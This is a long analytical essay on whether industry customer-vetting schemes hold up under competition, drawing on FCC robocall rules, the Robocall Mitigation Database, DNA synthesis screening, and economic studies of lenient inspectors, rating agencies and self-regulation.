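# Whether shared customer vetting survives competition for customers

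## Who vets customers, and three meanings of a scheme that holds up

Customer vetting means that a seller checks would-be buyers to keep out people who would use the service for crime. Banks have been legally required to do it for decades. Telephone companies, card payment processors, sellers of internet domain names and cloud computing companies now do it too, under very different kinds of rules, and some policy proposals would extend it to companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) or run AI models for customers. The sellers in each of these industries compete. Pessimists argue that a firm that turns customers away loses their business to a rival, that outsiders can hardly tell which rivals are careless, and that those who could punish a careless firm have reasons not to. If they are right, a shared standard will weaken over time, however strict its written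 rules are.

In a hypothetical case, a man asks a telephone company for a service that can place thousands of calls a day. His address is a rented mailbox, his website is a week old and he wants to pay in cryptocurrency. The company refuses him, so that afternoon he signs up with a competitor that asks fewer questions. By evening he is calling strangers and pretending to be their bank. The first company obeyed every rule and lost a sale, but its refusal prevented none of the calls. Criminologists call this displacement, which here means that refused customers move to a laxer provider instead of leaving the market.

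### What vetting consists of, and what it costs

Vetting has four parts. The seller establishes who the customer is, asks what they want the service for, watches how they use it, and refuses or cuts off those who fail these checks. The trade term for the first three parts is "know your customer", or KYC. A seller that does thorough KYC but doesn't act on the results isn't vetting its customers.

Customer vetting comes from banking. In 2001 the US Congress told the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying anyone who opens an account. Banks must now collect each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, verify them, and keep the records for five years after the account closes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone service, used these rules as its model when it consulted on stricter checks in *Advanced Methods to Target and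 Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026). Telephone companies already had to take "affirmative, effective measures" against customers who place illegal calls, but the FCC had let each company decide what those measures were.

Under the FCC's plan, a new customer would give a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second telephone number. Customers who want to call in bulk would also state their purpose, such as marketing or a political campaign, and support their identity with documents such as proof of incorporation. The FCC's warning signs include a virtual office presented as a physical address. Monitoring continues after these initial checks. A company that claims to be American but sends its calls from a foreign internet address warrants another check, as does a dormant account that suddenly places many calls. The FCC has been most specific about termination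 between telephone companies that buy from one another. Its companion proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), would require a company that cuts off another to record its reasons and give five business days' notice.

A provider can collect a customer's details without checking them. In February 2024 a customer opened two accounts with Telnyx, a US company that sells calling and messaging over the internet, and sent out recorded calls from a fictitious FCC "Fraud Prevention Team", many of them to FCC staff. A year later the FCC proposed a fine. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Telnyx LLC for Alleged Robocall Violations* (2025), the FCC alleged that Telnyx had collected names, postal and email addresses and IP addresses but had done nothing to corroborate them, and that the names and addresses were fake. Telnyx's chief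 executive, Casem (2025), answered in *Notice of Apparent Liability* that an outside fraud-scoring service had screened the accounts and that Telnyx had shut them down within 17 hours. The National Law Review reported that the fine was still only a proposal most of a year after it was proposed.

Such checks cost a seller money, slow its sign-ups and lose it sales. Telnyx pays one firm to score sign-ups for fraud risk, another to watch payments and another to verify risky customers from photographs. It limits new accounts to ten simultaneous calls until they pass a further review. Casem declared that Telnyx had blocked about 49.5 per cent of attempted sign-ups and that it "loses substantial business to competitors" because of its strictness. That declaration was part of a defence against a fine, and many of the blocked applicants were presumably fraudsters, so the percentage is a poor guide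 to lost revenue. The customer complaints that Telnyx attached to its reply are better evidence. One customer, unwilling to wait after Telnyx asked for the identity form a second time, moved to a rival called Clicksend and sent a first text message within half a day, including the time it took to write the software. Nothing in the complaint suggests fraud.

The FCC expects its plan to add minimal cost, because many companies already make such checks. That estimate covers the cost of compliance but not the loss of a customer who leaves for Clicksend. Broadband Breakfast reported that a trade group, the Cloud Communications Alliance, asked the FCC to let a new seller rely on an earlier seller's checks, since rigorous checks burden customers and providers alike. The FCC declined for the time being, partly because it feared a loophole, evidently that the most careless seller's approval would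 then be good everywhere.

All of this assumes that the seller deals directly with the customer. Often a reseller buys the service and sells it on, so the original provider never meets the person who uses it. The provider can then vet only the reseller, and must trust the reseller to vet its own customers.

### Four industries

National carriers and many small firms that sell calling over the internet provide telephone service. Governments want them to keep out people who place fraudulent automated calls, or robocalls. In the United States, the FCC sets the basic duty, and bodies run by the telephone companies add technical rules.

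In card payments, the sellers that vet customers are acquirers, the banks or licensed firms that give shops access to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. They are supposed to keep out merchants who charge cards for goods that never arrive, sell illegal products, or disguise what they sell. The card networks write the rules, and each acquirer is accountable to the network for its merchants.

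Registrars are companies accredited to sell domain names, the addresses of websites, to the public. Abuse here means registering names for phishing (fake sites that trick people into giving up passwords) or for spreading malicious software. Registrars' contract with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that coordinates the naming system, requires them to act on such abuse.

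Cloud companies rent out computers over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest in the West, and many small hosting firms offer similar services. Some customers rent machines to attack other networks or send spam, and some use someone else's credit card to rent machines for mining cryptocurrency. Cloud companies must follow criminal and sanctions law like any other company, but no outside body sets a common standard for vetting their customers, and each company writes its own terms of use.

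### Five arrangements that go by one name

People tend to use "industry vetting" for five arrangements, which differ in who makes the rule and who can act against a seller that ignores it.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who can punish a lax seller | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that competitors govern | The competing firms, through a board | The same body | Telephones (call signing and call tracing) |
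| A network owner's rules | The company that owns the network | The owner, through fines or exclusion | Payment cards |
| A regulator's register | A government agency | The agency, by striking a firm off | Telephones (the Robocall Mitigation Database) |
| A clause in an accreditation contract | The accrediting body, in negotiation with sellers | The accrediting body, by ending the accreditation | Domain names |
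| Each firm's own abuse team | Each firm for itself | No industry body | Cloud computing |

A vetting scheme here means any arrangement that expects competing firms to check customers against a common standard, whoever runs it. An industry vetting consortium is a vetting scheme in which the competing firms themselves govern the body that sets and enforces the rules. Only the arrangement at the top of the table is a consortium. Cloud abuse teams are not a vetting scheme, because they share no standard.

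A consortium that wants to expel a member needs votes from that member's competitors, suppliers and customers, while a card network can fine an acquirer without asking the other acquirers. Visa and Mastercard used to be more like consortia, because banks owned them jointly until Mastercard went public in 2006 and Visa in 2008. Domain name registrars negotiate their contract with ICANN but do not govern ICANN.

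The telephone industry does not fit neatly into one category because it has both a regulator's register and self-governed bodies. Telephone companies describe on the register what they do to prevent illegal calls, and they may accept calls only from other companies listed there. This is a duty to refuse, meaning a rule that obliges every other provider to stop dealing with a firm outside the scheme. The FCC can also impose this duty against individual firms. In November 2026 it barred eight companies that had not answered requests to trace calls and gave all other providers two days to stop taking their traffic, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

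The self-governed side has two bodies. A Governance Authority, with a board drawn from the industry, decides which companies may obtain the digital certificates for signing calls. When a company signs a call, it states how well it knows the caller. The other body, the Industry Traceback Group, traces suspicious calls back to their source. The group's *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021) describes a collaboration of wireline, wireless, cable and internet telephone companies that dates from 2015. Rupy (2026), a lawyer who helped to develop the group, told a House subcommittee that it has been the FCC's designated traceback consortium since July 2020. Its members can discipline one another. According to Casem, the group suspended Telnyx over the proposed fine before the FCC had issued any final order. Neither body is wholly independent of the state. The FCC declined to intervene in 2020 but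 now wants to dictate part of the Governance Authority's admission policy.

### Formal survival, compliance and effectiveness

A vetting scheme can hold up in three senses. *Formal survival* means the rule stays in force. *Compliance* means members follow it. *Effectiveness* means refused customers cannot get the service elsewhere. People who argue about whether vetting "works" often have different senses in mind.

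Suppose that twelve companies sell bulk text messaging in a country, and eleven of them agree to refuse any sender who cannot prove a business address. Five years later the agreement still stands, and inspectors posing as customers find that all eleven companies apply it every time. In the fifth year the eleven refuse 1,000 senders, but 900 of these move to the twelfth company, which never signed, and send the same fraudulent messages from there. The scheme has survived and its members comply with it, yet nine out of ten of the senders they refused are still operating. All eleven can see that the twelfth company gained those 900 customers.

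Effectiveness comes in degrees, though the example partly hides this. The 900 may have lost a week, or paid the twelfth company double. The FCC concedes that fraudsters will look for new ways in despite its plans, but hopes that the added "friction" will reduce their profits. A scheme that makes abuse slower or more expensive has achieved something even if it shuts nobody out for good.

Formal survival is the easiest of these to establish, because the contract, rulebook or regulation and its amendments are usually public. A researcher can see whether firms have left or the terms have become weaker.

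The best evidence of compliance is an audit or an undercover sign-up. Records of fines are weaker, because a year without fines may mean either that everyone complied or that nobody checked. Where a rule names no specific steps, compliance becomes a matter of opinion. Telnyx's defence rested largely on this point, since the FCC had said repeatedly that it did not expect "perfection". The reply also quotes Nathan Simington, then an FCC commissioner, on an earlier case against another phone company, Lingo Telecom, which had carried robocalls imitating President Biden. Simington wrote that Lingo "probably complied with industry standards" and deplored how lax those standards were, so in his view a firm can comply and still let abusers in.

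Evidence of effectiveness is scarce because it has to come from outside the scheme's membership. The ideal study would follow refused customers and record where they went, how long it took and what they paid. Industry-wide totals of abuse are a rougher substitute, since they rise and fall for many other reasons. Averages across companies also mislead. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers account for 80 per cent of the illegal calls in its data, so a survey could find that nearly every telephone company vets properly while fraudsters still have all the capacity they need.

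Other patterns can look like displacement in the figures. According to written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, when one fraudulent caller or complicit provider disappears from the network, another quickly takes its place. The newcomer may be a different criminal who saw an opening, in which case the refusal did work on the person refused, or it may be the same operator under a new company name. The FCC has proposed that telephone companies ask any firm whose calls they carry whether another provider has ever refused it or cut it off. The answers would be the closest thing yet to a record of displacement.

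An operator could easily get around a question about earlier refusals by signing up under a new company name. Commsrisk's *I Will Work from the Backend* reprints chat messages that Indiana's attorney general filed in court and whose authenticity is unproven. In them, the FCC has ordered a small telephone company to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and its operator tells a supplier that he will close the company and sign up again through a new one. "On paper my name will not be there," he writes. The supplier has already sent him the sign-up link for new customers and offered the same line of credit as before, and replies that he understands. No competitor was involved, and the new company would have had no earlier refusals to report.

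## The argument that competition weakens vetting, and the evidence for each premise

The supplier in the Indiana messages, if they are genuine, needed no rival to tempt it. Competition adds to the temptation, and the pessimists' argument rests on four premises:

1. Refusal costs the refuser. Turning a customer away loses revenue, while the harm of accepting falls on others.
2. A rival will serve. A refused customer can buy much the same service from another firm.
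3. Lax vetting is hard to see. Other firms and the enforcer cannot easily tell who is vetting badly.
4. The enforcer is reluctant. Whoever could punish a lax firm loses by doing so, or lacks the power.

The pessimists conclude that competing firms will vet less and less carefully, and that people refused by careful firms will get the service anyway. On this account, compliance and effectiveness both fail, but the vetting rule could formally remain in place because a lax firm has little reason to campaign against a rule it can ignore. The rule may even protect the firm from blame.

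Premises 1 and 2 give a firm its motive, and Premises 3 and 4 explain why nothing restrains it. Premise 1 is false where a firm that admits a criminal is liable for the damage. A telephone company that had to refund every victim of the calls it carried would carefully check a new customer with a rented mailbox. Premise 2 is false where a duty to refuse binds every firm that could sell the service, including resellers and foreign companies. Audits defeat Premise 3, especially undercover sign-ups, which show how a firm treats a suspicious customer when it does not know it is being watched. Premise 4 is false where the enforcer does not sell the service and so loses no revenue by expelling a seller, although even an independent regulator may lack staff or legal powers to act.

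### What a penalty has to outweigh

These premises are matters of degree, and some simple arithmetic shows how they combine. Suppose that a doubtful customer would bring a firm a profit of G. If the firm accepts, the enforcer catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty F. A firm that cares only about money refuses the customer when

p × F > G, which is the same as F > G / p.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the profit from accepting a customer is $2,000 and the chance of detection is 2 per cent. That would be the chance if one in five such customers is a criminal and the enforcer traces one criminal in ten back to the seller. A $50,000 fine then costs the firm $1,000 on average, so accepting the customer is profitable. Refusing is the more profitable choice only if the fine is above $100,000, and better detection lowers that threshold quickly.

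| Chance of detection | Penalty above which the firm refuses a $2,000 customer |
|---|---|
| 2% | $100,000 |
| 5% | $40,000 |
| 20% | $10,000 |
| 50% | $4,000 |

An enforcer can raise the penalty instead, but only up to what the firm can pay. A company with $60,000 in the bank can lose no more than that, and its owner can start again under another name. Large companies are easier to deter this way. The FCC proposed to fine Telnyx $4.5 million, and a chance greater than 1 in 2,250 of paying that much would outweigh a profit of $2,000, provided the firm believes the FCC will collect.

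So far the customer's other options have not entered the calculation. They matter because a criminal customer also does some harm to the industry that serves him. People stop answering their phones, for instance, or the government tightens its rules. Let S be the part of this harm that falls on the firm itself, and q the chance that a refusal really stops the customer instead of sending him to a rival. The firm now refuses when

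p × F + q × S > G.

Suppose S is $3,000. If a rival will certainly serve the customer, q is zero, the firm suffers the $3,000 harm whether or not it refuses, and the necessary penalty is still $100,000. If half of all refused customers give up, the penalty only has to exceed $25,000. If refused customers have nowhere else to go, refusing saves the firm $3,000 and loses it $2,000, so the firm will refuse without any penalty.

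A scheme that closes most but not all of the market can backfire, because a company gains most from lax vetting when all the others are strict. A customer whom eleven companies have refused will pay the twelfth a great deal. If he offers it a profit of $10,000, then even if it counts the $3,000 of harm that its refusal would now prevent, it will refuse only if the penalty is above $350,000.

### Customers who leave, and gatekeepers who notice

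The arithmetic assumes that firms act only on calculation, but habit, conscience and reputation also influence them, so only evidence can show whether they behave as the arithmetic predicts. Some of the best evidence comes from gatekeepers outside the four industries, whose decisions governments have recorded by the million.

New York State licenses private garages to test the exhaust systems of cars. A garage that fails a car risks losing the owner's repair business, much as a telephone company that queries a new account risks losing it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines 28 million tests by 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely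 to return to the same station the next year, and a single car can bring a garage more than $2,000 of repair work a year, about half of it gross profit. These figures support Premises 1 and 2 by showing that failing a car costs the garage money and that the driver can go elsewhere.

Stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 points after adjusting for mileage, age, make, model and neighbourhood. Because about 93 per cent of cars pass anyway, Bennett and colleagues equate this with one extra pass for every hundred cars that ought to fail. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the sixth. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate at newly opened stations, most of which close within two years, by 0.22 points more than at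 established ones. This matters for vetting because a few careless newcomers can serve all the customers that established firms refuse.

The researchers also looked for cases in which competition should make no difference. Owners of luxury cars rarely shop around for a lenient garage, and nearby rivals had no significant effect on the pass rates of their cars. The researchers then compared older and newer cars, because faking a pass is harder for the newer ones. Inspectors read faults from the car's computer, which a mechanic can wipe beforehand. Wiping it also resets a set of "readiness" indicators, which return only after substantial driving. Cars built up to 2000 may take the test with two of these unset, and later cars with only one. Each nearby rival added about 0.25 points to the pass rate of the older cars and almost nothing to that of the newer ones, though the same garages faced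 the same rivals in both cases. Competition seems to have corrupted the test only where cheating was easy, so rules that make cheating harder may protect vetting from competition.

A third comparison fits the argument only in part. Some 442 stations test only their own fleets, such as municipal or utility vehicles, and have no outside customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours, which is consistent with the argument. But they fell by roughly 0.8 points for each neighbour, and if only competition mattered, they would have stayed level. Something else must differ between districts with many stations and districts with few, at least for fleets.

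New York enforced its rules. In 2010, after nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits and complaints from the public, the authorities revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Together these equal about 1.5 per cent of the stations in the study, so the hypothetical detection rate of 2 per cent is plausible.

*Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) replicates the finding in Sweden, using 22.5 million roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. The market was heavily regulated, and its designers had tried to remove incentives to break the rules. Stations in highly competitive areas were still more lenient, even after the study corrected for the possibility that stations open where cars are more likely to pass.

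Both studies concern services whose customers want little besides a lenient answer. A business that buys telephone service also cares about price and call quality, so a strict company has other ways to keep it. The effect in New York is also small, though clear. The overall pass rate was not close to 100 per cent, so most garages near a rival must still have failed most of the cars that the computer flagged.

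### When a good name is worth protecting

Companies pay rating agencies to publish a judgement of how likely they are to repay their debts. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business. Then the share of corporate bond ratings issued by a third agency, Fitch, rose from less than a tenth in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third in 2007, and it rose much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded. Their data covered 19,630 annual ratings of firms and several hundred thousand ratings of bonds from 1995 to 2006.

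Their ratings became more generous where Fitch had a larger market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference, about one firm in five had a rating one step better than it otherwise would have. Comparing each firm only with itself over time reduced this to one firm in nine, with weaker statistical support. The ratings were also less informative to investors. In one calculation, where competition was low, firms with a poor ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one, but only 2.2 times as likely where competition was high.

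This result is hard to explain by customers leaving for a more lenient agency, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate nearly every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. A company could add a Fitch rating but could not escape the other two. Becker and Milbourn suggest that a reputation for accuracy costs money to build and brings profit later, so a firm invests less in it when it expects rivals to take much of that profit. By the same reasoning, a seller with thin margins might neglect its vetting even if none of the customers it refused found another provider.

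The finding is contested. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but found no relation between Fitch's growth and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry features that could drive both. The evidence on government debt is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, ratings by the two large agencies were higher after Fitch gained market share and lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, gained it, while regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. The emissions studies deserve more weight than the ratings result because they cover far more decisions and make sharper comparisons.

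Competition has made gatekeepers better in other markets. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite research on agencies that rate insurance companies, where the arrival of a second agency improved the information in the ratings, and work showing that competition has good effects on stock analysts. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' forecasts they use, and they learn within months whether the forecasts were right. But the company that pays for a bond rating wants a flattering one, and it may take ten or twenty years to find out that the rating was wrong.

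More broadly, *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes its authors' own study, which found that product-market competition effectively deters corporate misconduct. Firms under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in the market afterward, but the effect was significant only if customers had competitors to turn to.

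These results are compatible with those from New York because the misconduct harms different people. A customer who learns that a firm has cheated or endangered people can punish it by going to a rival, and competition makes that threat credible. A driver with a polluting car gains from a false pass and has no wish to punish anyone. Customer vetting resembles the exhaust test, since the customer whom the seller ought to refuse benefits from lax vetting, and the victims of that customer's telephone calls are usually not the seller's customers. Respectable customers may still care whom else their provider serves, for example if other carriers start to block every call from a provider that also serves fraudsters. Where that happens, strict vetting attracts business and Premise 1 begins to fail.

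Thanassoulis (2022) reached a related conclusion with an economic model, in which markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising in a niche, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. A firm that vets could specialise in customers who want its other customers to be legitimate. The emotional condition is harder for a telephone company to meet, because the people who approve a suspicious account see only a database record and never hear the victim.

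### Standards without a policeman

Premises 3 and 4 concern detection and punishment. The best-documented test of a standard that lacked both is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical industry association launched in 1989. Public trust in the industry had collapsed after a disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) makes the same point as the second half of Premise 1, that the costs of a failure to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry and not just on the firm responsible.

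Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes required members to work on reducing pollution but did not specify an amount. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. The board consisted of executives from chemical firms, one of whom described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties the board could impose, and it had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

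*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and measured each factory against others of its size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each firm with itself before and after joining or leaving, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Neither test found any evidence that membership helped. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so an association that reported only its members' progress could have presented the program as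 a success.

Later work both criticised and reinforced this. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that few firms had joined or left during the period, which makes a before-and-after comparison imprecise, and that King and Lenox had estimated factory output from unreliable figures. They also worried that firms join for reasons connected with their pollution, so they predicted membership from facts about a company's other factories. For example, pressure from regulators on a plant in New Jersey may lead its owner to join, but should not directly change emissions at the owner's plant in Louisiana. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), applied this method to 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per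 cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme, about four years' worth of the industry's average annual reduction.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two authors, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit, but they differ enough to make its size uncertain. Premise 1 may explain the difference between accidents and pollution. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and injure its own workers, while legal emissions affect people outside the company. If so, a voluntary code can help firms do what is already in their interest but does much less where the harm falls on outsiders.

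Responsible Care also shows that a scheme can be useful to its members without changing how they behave. In the chemical industry, one firm's accident harms other firms too. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Some of the decline could reflect real improvements in safety. But King and Lenox warned that a common standard can work as a "smoke screen", because it makes careful and careless companies look alike, so outsiders cannot single out the careless ones. A vetting scheme carries the same danger if membership is taken as proof of good conduct.

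The association later required outside auditors to certify members, an obvious response to Premise 3. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that mandatory certification, which began in 2005, had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Members may already have been avoiding accidents in their own interest, leaving certification little to improve. Or the auditors may have been lenient, since an auditor paid by the firm it audits has a reason to be.

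King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the self-regulatory body of American nuclear plants, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, and government regulation had reduced competition between them. It also had the backing of a federal regulator, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King returned to the point in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that effective programmes draw on coercion from government or campaigning organisations and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially. Such a programme can work even if the industry's board is reluctant to punish members, as long as someone else is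 willing to.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat went further and deliberately changed the incentives. Since 1996 the most polluting factories there have had to submit an annual report from a private environmental auditor, whom the factory chose and paid. The state could strip dishonest auditors of their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Even so, a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

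Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with a state pollution regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half the plants stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the work. Independent engineers revisited a random fifth of the sites without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

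Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard, often with a reading just below the legal limit. The new arrangement cut such false reports by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. Factories responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which had most to fear from an accurate report, made the largest reductions.

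The experiment changed all the conditions of the pessimists' argument at once. A plant could no longer choose a more lenient auditor, an auditor lost no income by reporting the truth, repeat visits exposed false readings, and auditors were paid from a fund that sold no audits. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most, although Duflo and colleagues offer some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy had its own effect.

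The surprise visits in the Gujarat reform transfer to vetting, but random assignment, its most radical part, does not, because no government is likely to assign customers to telephone companies at random. An enforcer could send test customers with bad documents to a random fifth of sellers each year. In the invented example above, raising the chance of detection from 2 to 20 per cent cuts the penalty required from $100,000 to $10,000, which even a small seller might be able to pay.

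### DNA to order

Companies that make DNA to order have tried to vet their customers through an industry consortium. A customer sends a genetic sequence over the internet, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. Nearly all buyers are legitimate laboratories, but someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a short, slightly altered fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a home address in London.

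Five competing sellers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members write the rules and decide who may join. They agree to compare ordered genes with a database of regulated pathogens, check who the customer is, keep records for eight years and refuse orders they cannot clear. The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. It has no power over other sellers, which have no duty to refuse orders, so a laboratory can still buy from them.

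Screening costs members money that outsiders can save. Software does most of the comparison, but a trained biologist has to judge the orders it flags, and that labour has not become cheaper as quickly as DNA has. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the World Economic Forum warned in 2020 that screening would therefore take up a growing share of the price. Non-profit groups have since released free screening software, but a seller still has to pay the biologist and loses the sale when it refuses an order.

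Premise 3 is weaker in this industry than in most, because anyone with permission can place a test order. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers. Thirty-six shipped them, including members of the consortium. This is strong evidence that the vetting was ineffective, but little evidence that competition weakened it, because the disguise was designed to defeat the software and a seller that fully intended to refuse such orders would have shipped the fragments too. A test of the four premises would need undisguised orders from dubious customers and a comparison of how members and non-members responded.

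Governments have begun to intervene. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which researchers who spend federal money would buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen. This reverses Premise 1, since a seller that does not screen would lose federally funded customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Later proposals would regulate sellers directly. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require screening, and early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the US Commerce Department write binding rules. Either law would apply to sellers that never joined the consortium, which its members cannot compel to screen.

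## The Robocall Mitigation Database: a public register that controls admission

The FCC has kept the Robocall Mitigation Database since 2021. It bars American telephone companies from taking calls directly from any company not listed there, a power the DNA consortium lacks.

The register grew out of a 2019 law on call signing. Some companies could not yet sign their calls, so the FCC made them file a plan for keeping illegal calls off their networks. It now requires a filing from every company that starts, relays or delivers calls, including resellers that own no equipment.

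### How a listing works

The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposes many changes to the register and gives the fullest account of how it works. To enter it, a company fills in a form on the FCC's website, giving its business name, address, owners and affiliates, and stating whether it signs its calls. The company promises to answer any request to trace a suspicious call within 24 hours, and uploads a plan describing how it keeps illegal calls off its network. An officer signs the filing under penalty of perjury. Anyone can then read the filing in the database.

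If the FCC removes a company's filing, other telephone companies have two business days to stop taking its calls, except emergency calls, and the company cannot file again until two FCC bureaus consent. The FCC has no direct authority over carriers abroad, but it forbids American carriers to accept calls from unlisted foreign companies if those calls display a US number.

This duty to refuse weakens Premise 2, that a rival will serve a refused customer. Suppose a careful company refuses the man with the rented mailbox, and he finds a careless one. Under a voluntary code, the careless company could serve him for as long as it liked, but the FCC can strike it off the register. No other network may then take its calls, so they reach almost nobody. The company therefore risks losing its whole business, including its honest customers.

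But the duty applies to telephone companies, not callers. There is no list of refused callers, and the man may try any company still on the register, which holds more than 11,000 filings. Premise 2 therefore fails only if the FCC keeps careless companies off the register.

For most of the register's life, a company could get on the list by submitting the form, and any serious review came afterwards. Some companies uploaded a tax document instead of a plan. Others, according to the FCC, sent a screenshot of the FCC's own website or a general explanation of how call signing works. Some plans arrive as files that software cannot search, and the FCC suspects that some companies do this on purpose. In July 2026, the register held 6,689 filings in which companies claimed full or partial call signing, but only 2,143 companies were on the list of those authorised to sign. Affiliates that share one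 authorisation may explain part of the gap, but both lists are public, and a simple comparison would have raised doubts about the filings years earlier.

The FCC has adopted a $100 filing fee, which had not taken effect by July 2026. The money would go to the Treasury's general fund, so it would not pay for the analysts and lawyers who review the filings. The FCC has too few reviewers for 11,000 filings, which partly fits Premise 4.

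### Removals for paperwork and removals for conduct

The FCC's tighter filing rules took effect on 26 February 2024, and thousands of companies did not update their filings. The FCC emailed them in March and set a new deadline in April. On 10 December 2024 it ordered 2,411 of them to correct their filings or explain themselves. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies, then another 1,203 on 25 August. A company that ignored the original deadline stayed on the register for 18 months.

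These two August orders account for 1,388 of the FCC's removals. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports a total of more than 1,400 since January 2025. The legal ground for both orders was missing information, so the FCC did not have to show that any of the companies had carried an illegal call.

The two groups nevertheless differed. According to the FCC (2025), each of the first 185 companies had appeared in at least one traceback because it had started a suspicious call, brought one into the country, or not replied. The FCC made no such statement about the 1,203. For the 185, the paperwork offence gave the FCC a quick way to remove companies that it already had other reasons to distrust.

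Many of the 1,203 companies soon asked to be reinstated. The FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), an order to 35 of them, describes a "large influx" of requests and explains that the agency provisionally reinstated companies to spare their customers disruption. To qualify, a company had only to send an email and attempt to correct its filing. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the FCC told each of the 35 what was still missing and gave it 14 days. None replied, and on 24 March 2026 the FCC gave them another 14 days.

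Judging by the names of the 35, removal seems to be a poor measure of guilt. They include Optus Networks, a large Australian carrier, and several businesses that appear to deal in insurance or healthcare. FCC staff have noticed that some businesses file even though they do not consider themselves telephone companies, out of caution or because their telephone supplier insists. An insurance agency that filed needlessly in 2021 and then forgot about it could have lost its listing in 2025 without making any fraudulent calls.

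Removals for conduct have been far fewer. The table sets the main ones beside the two large paperwork orders.

| When | Companies | Ground for removal or blocking |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 185 | Missing information; all had appeared in tracebacks |
| August 2025 | 1,203 | Missing information |
| 2025 | 12, including BPO VOIP | Unanswered traceback requests |
| March 2026 | Belthrough | No response to a notice about suspected illegal calls |
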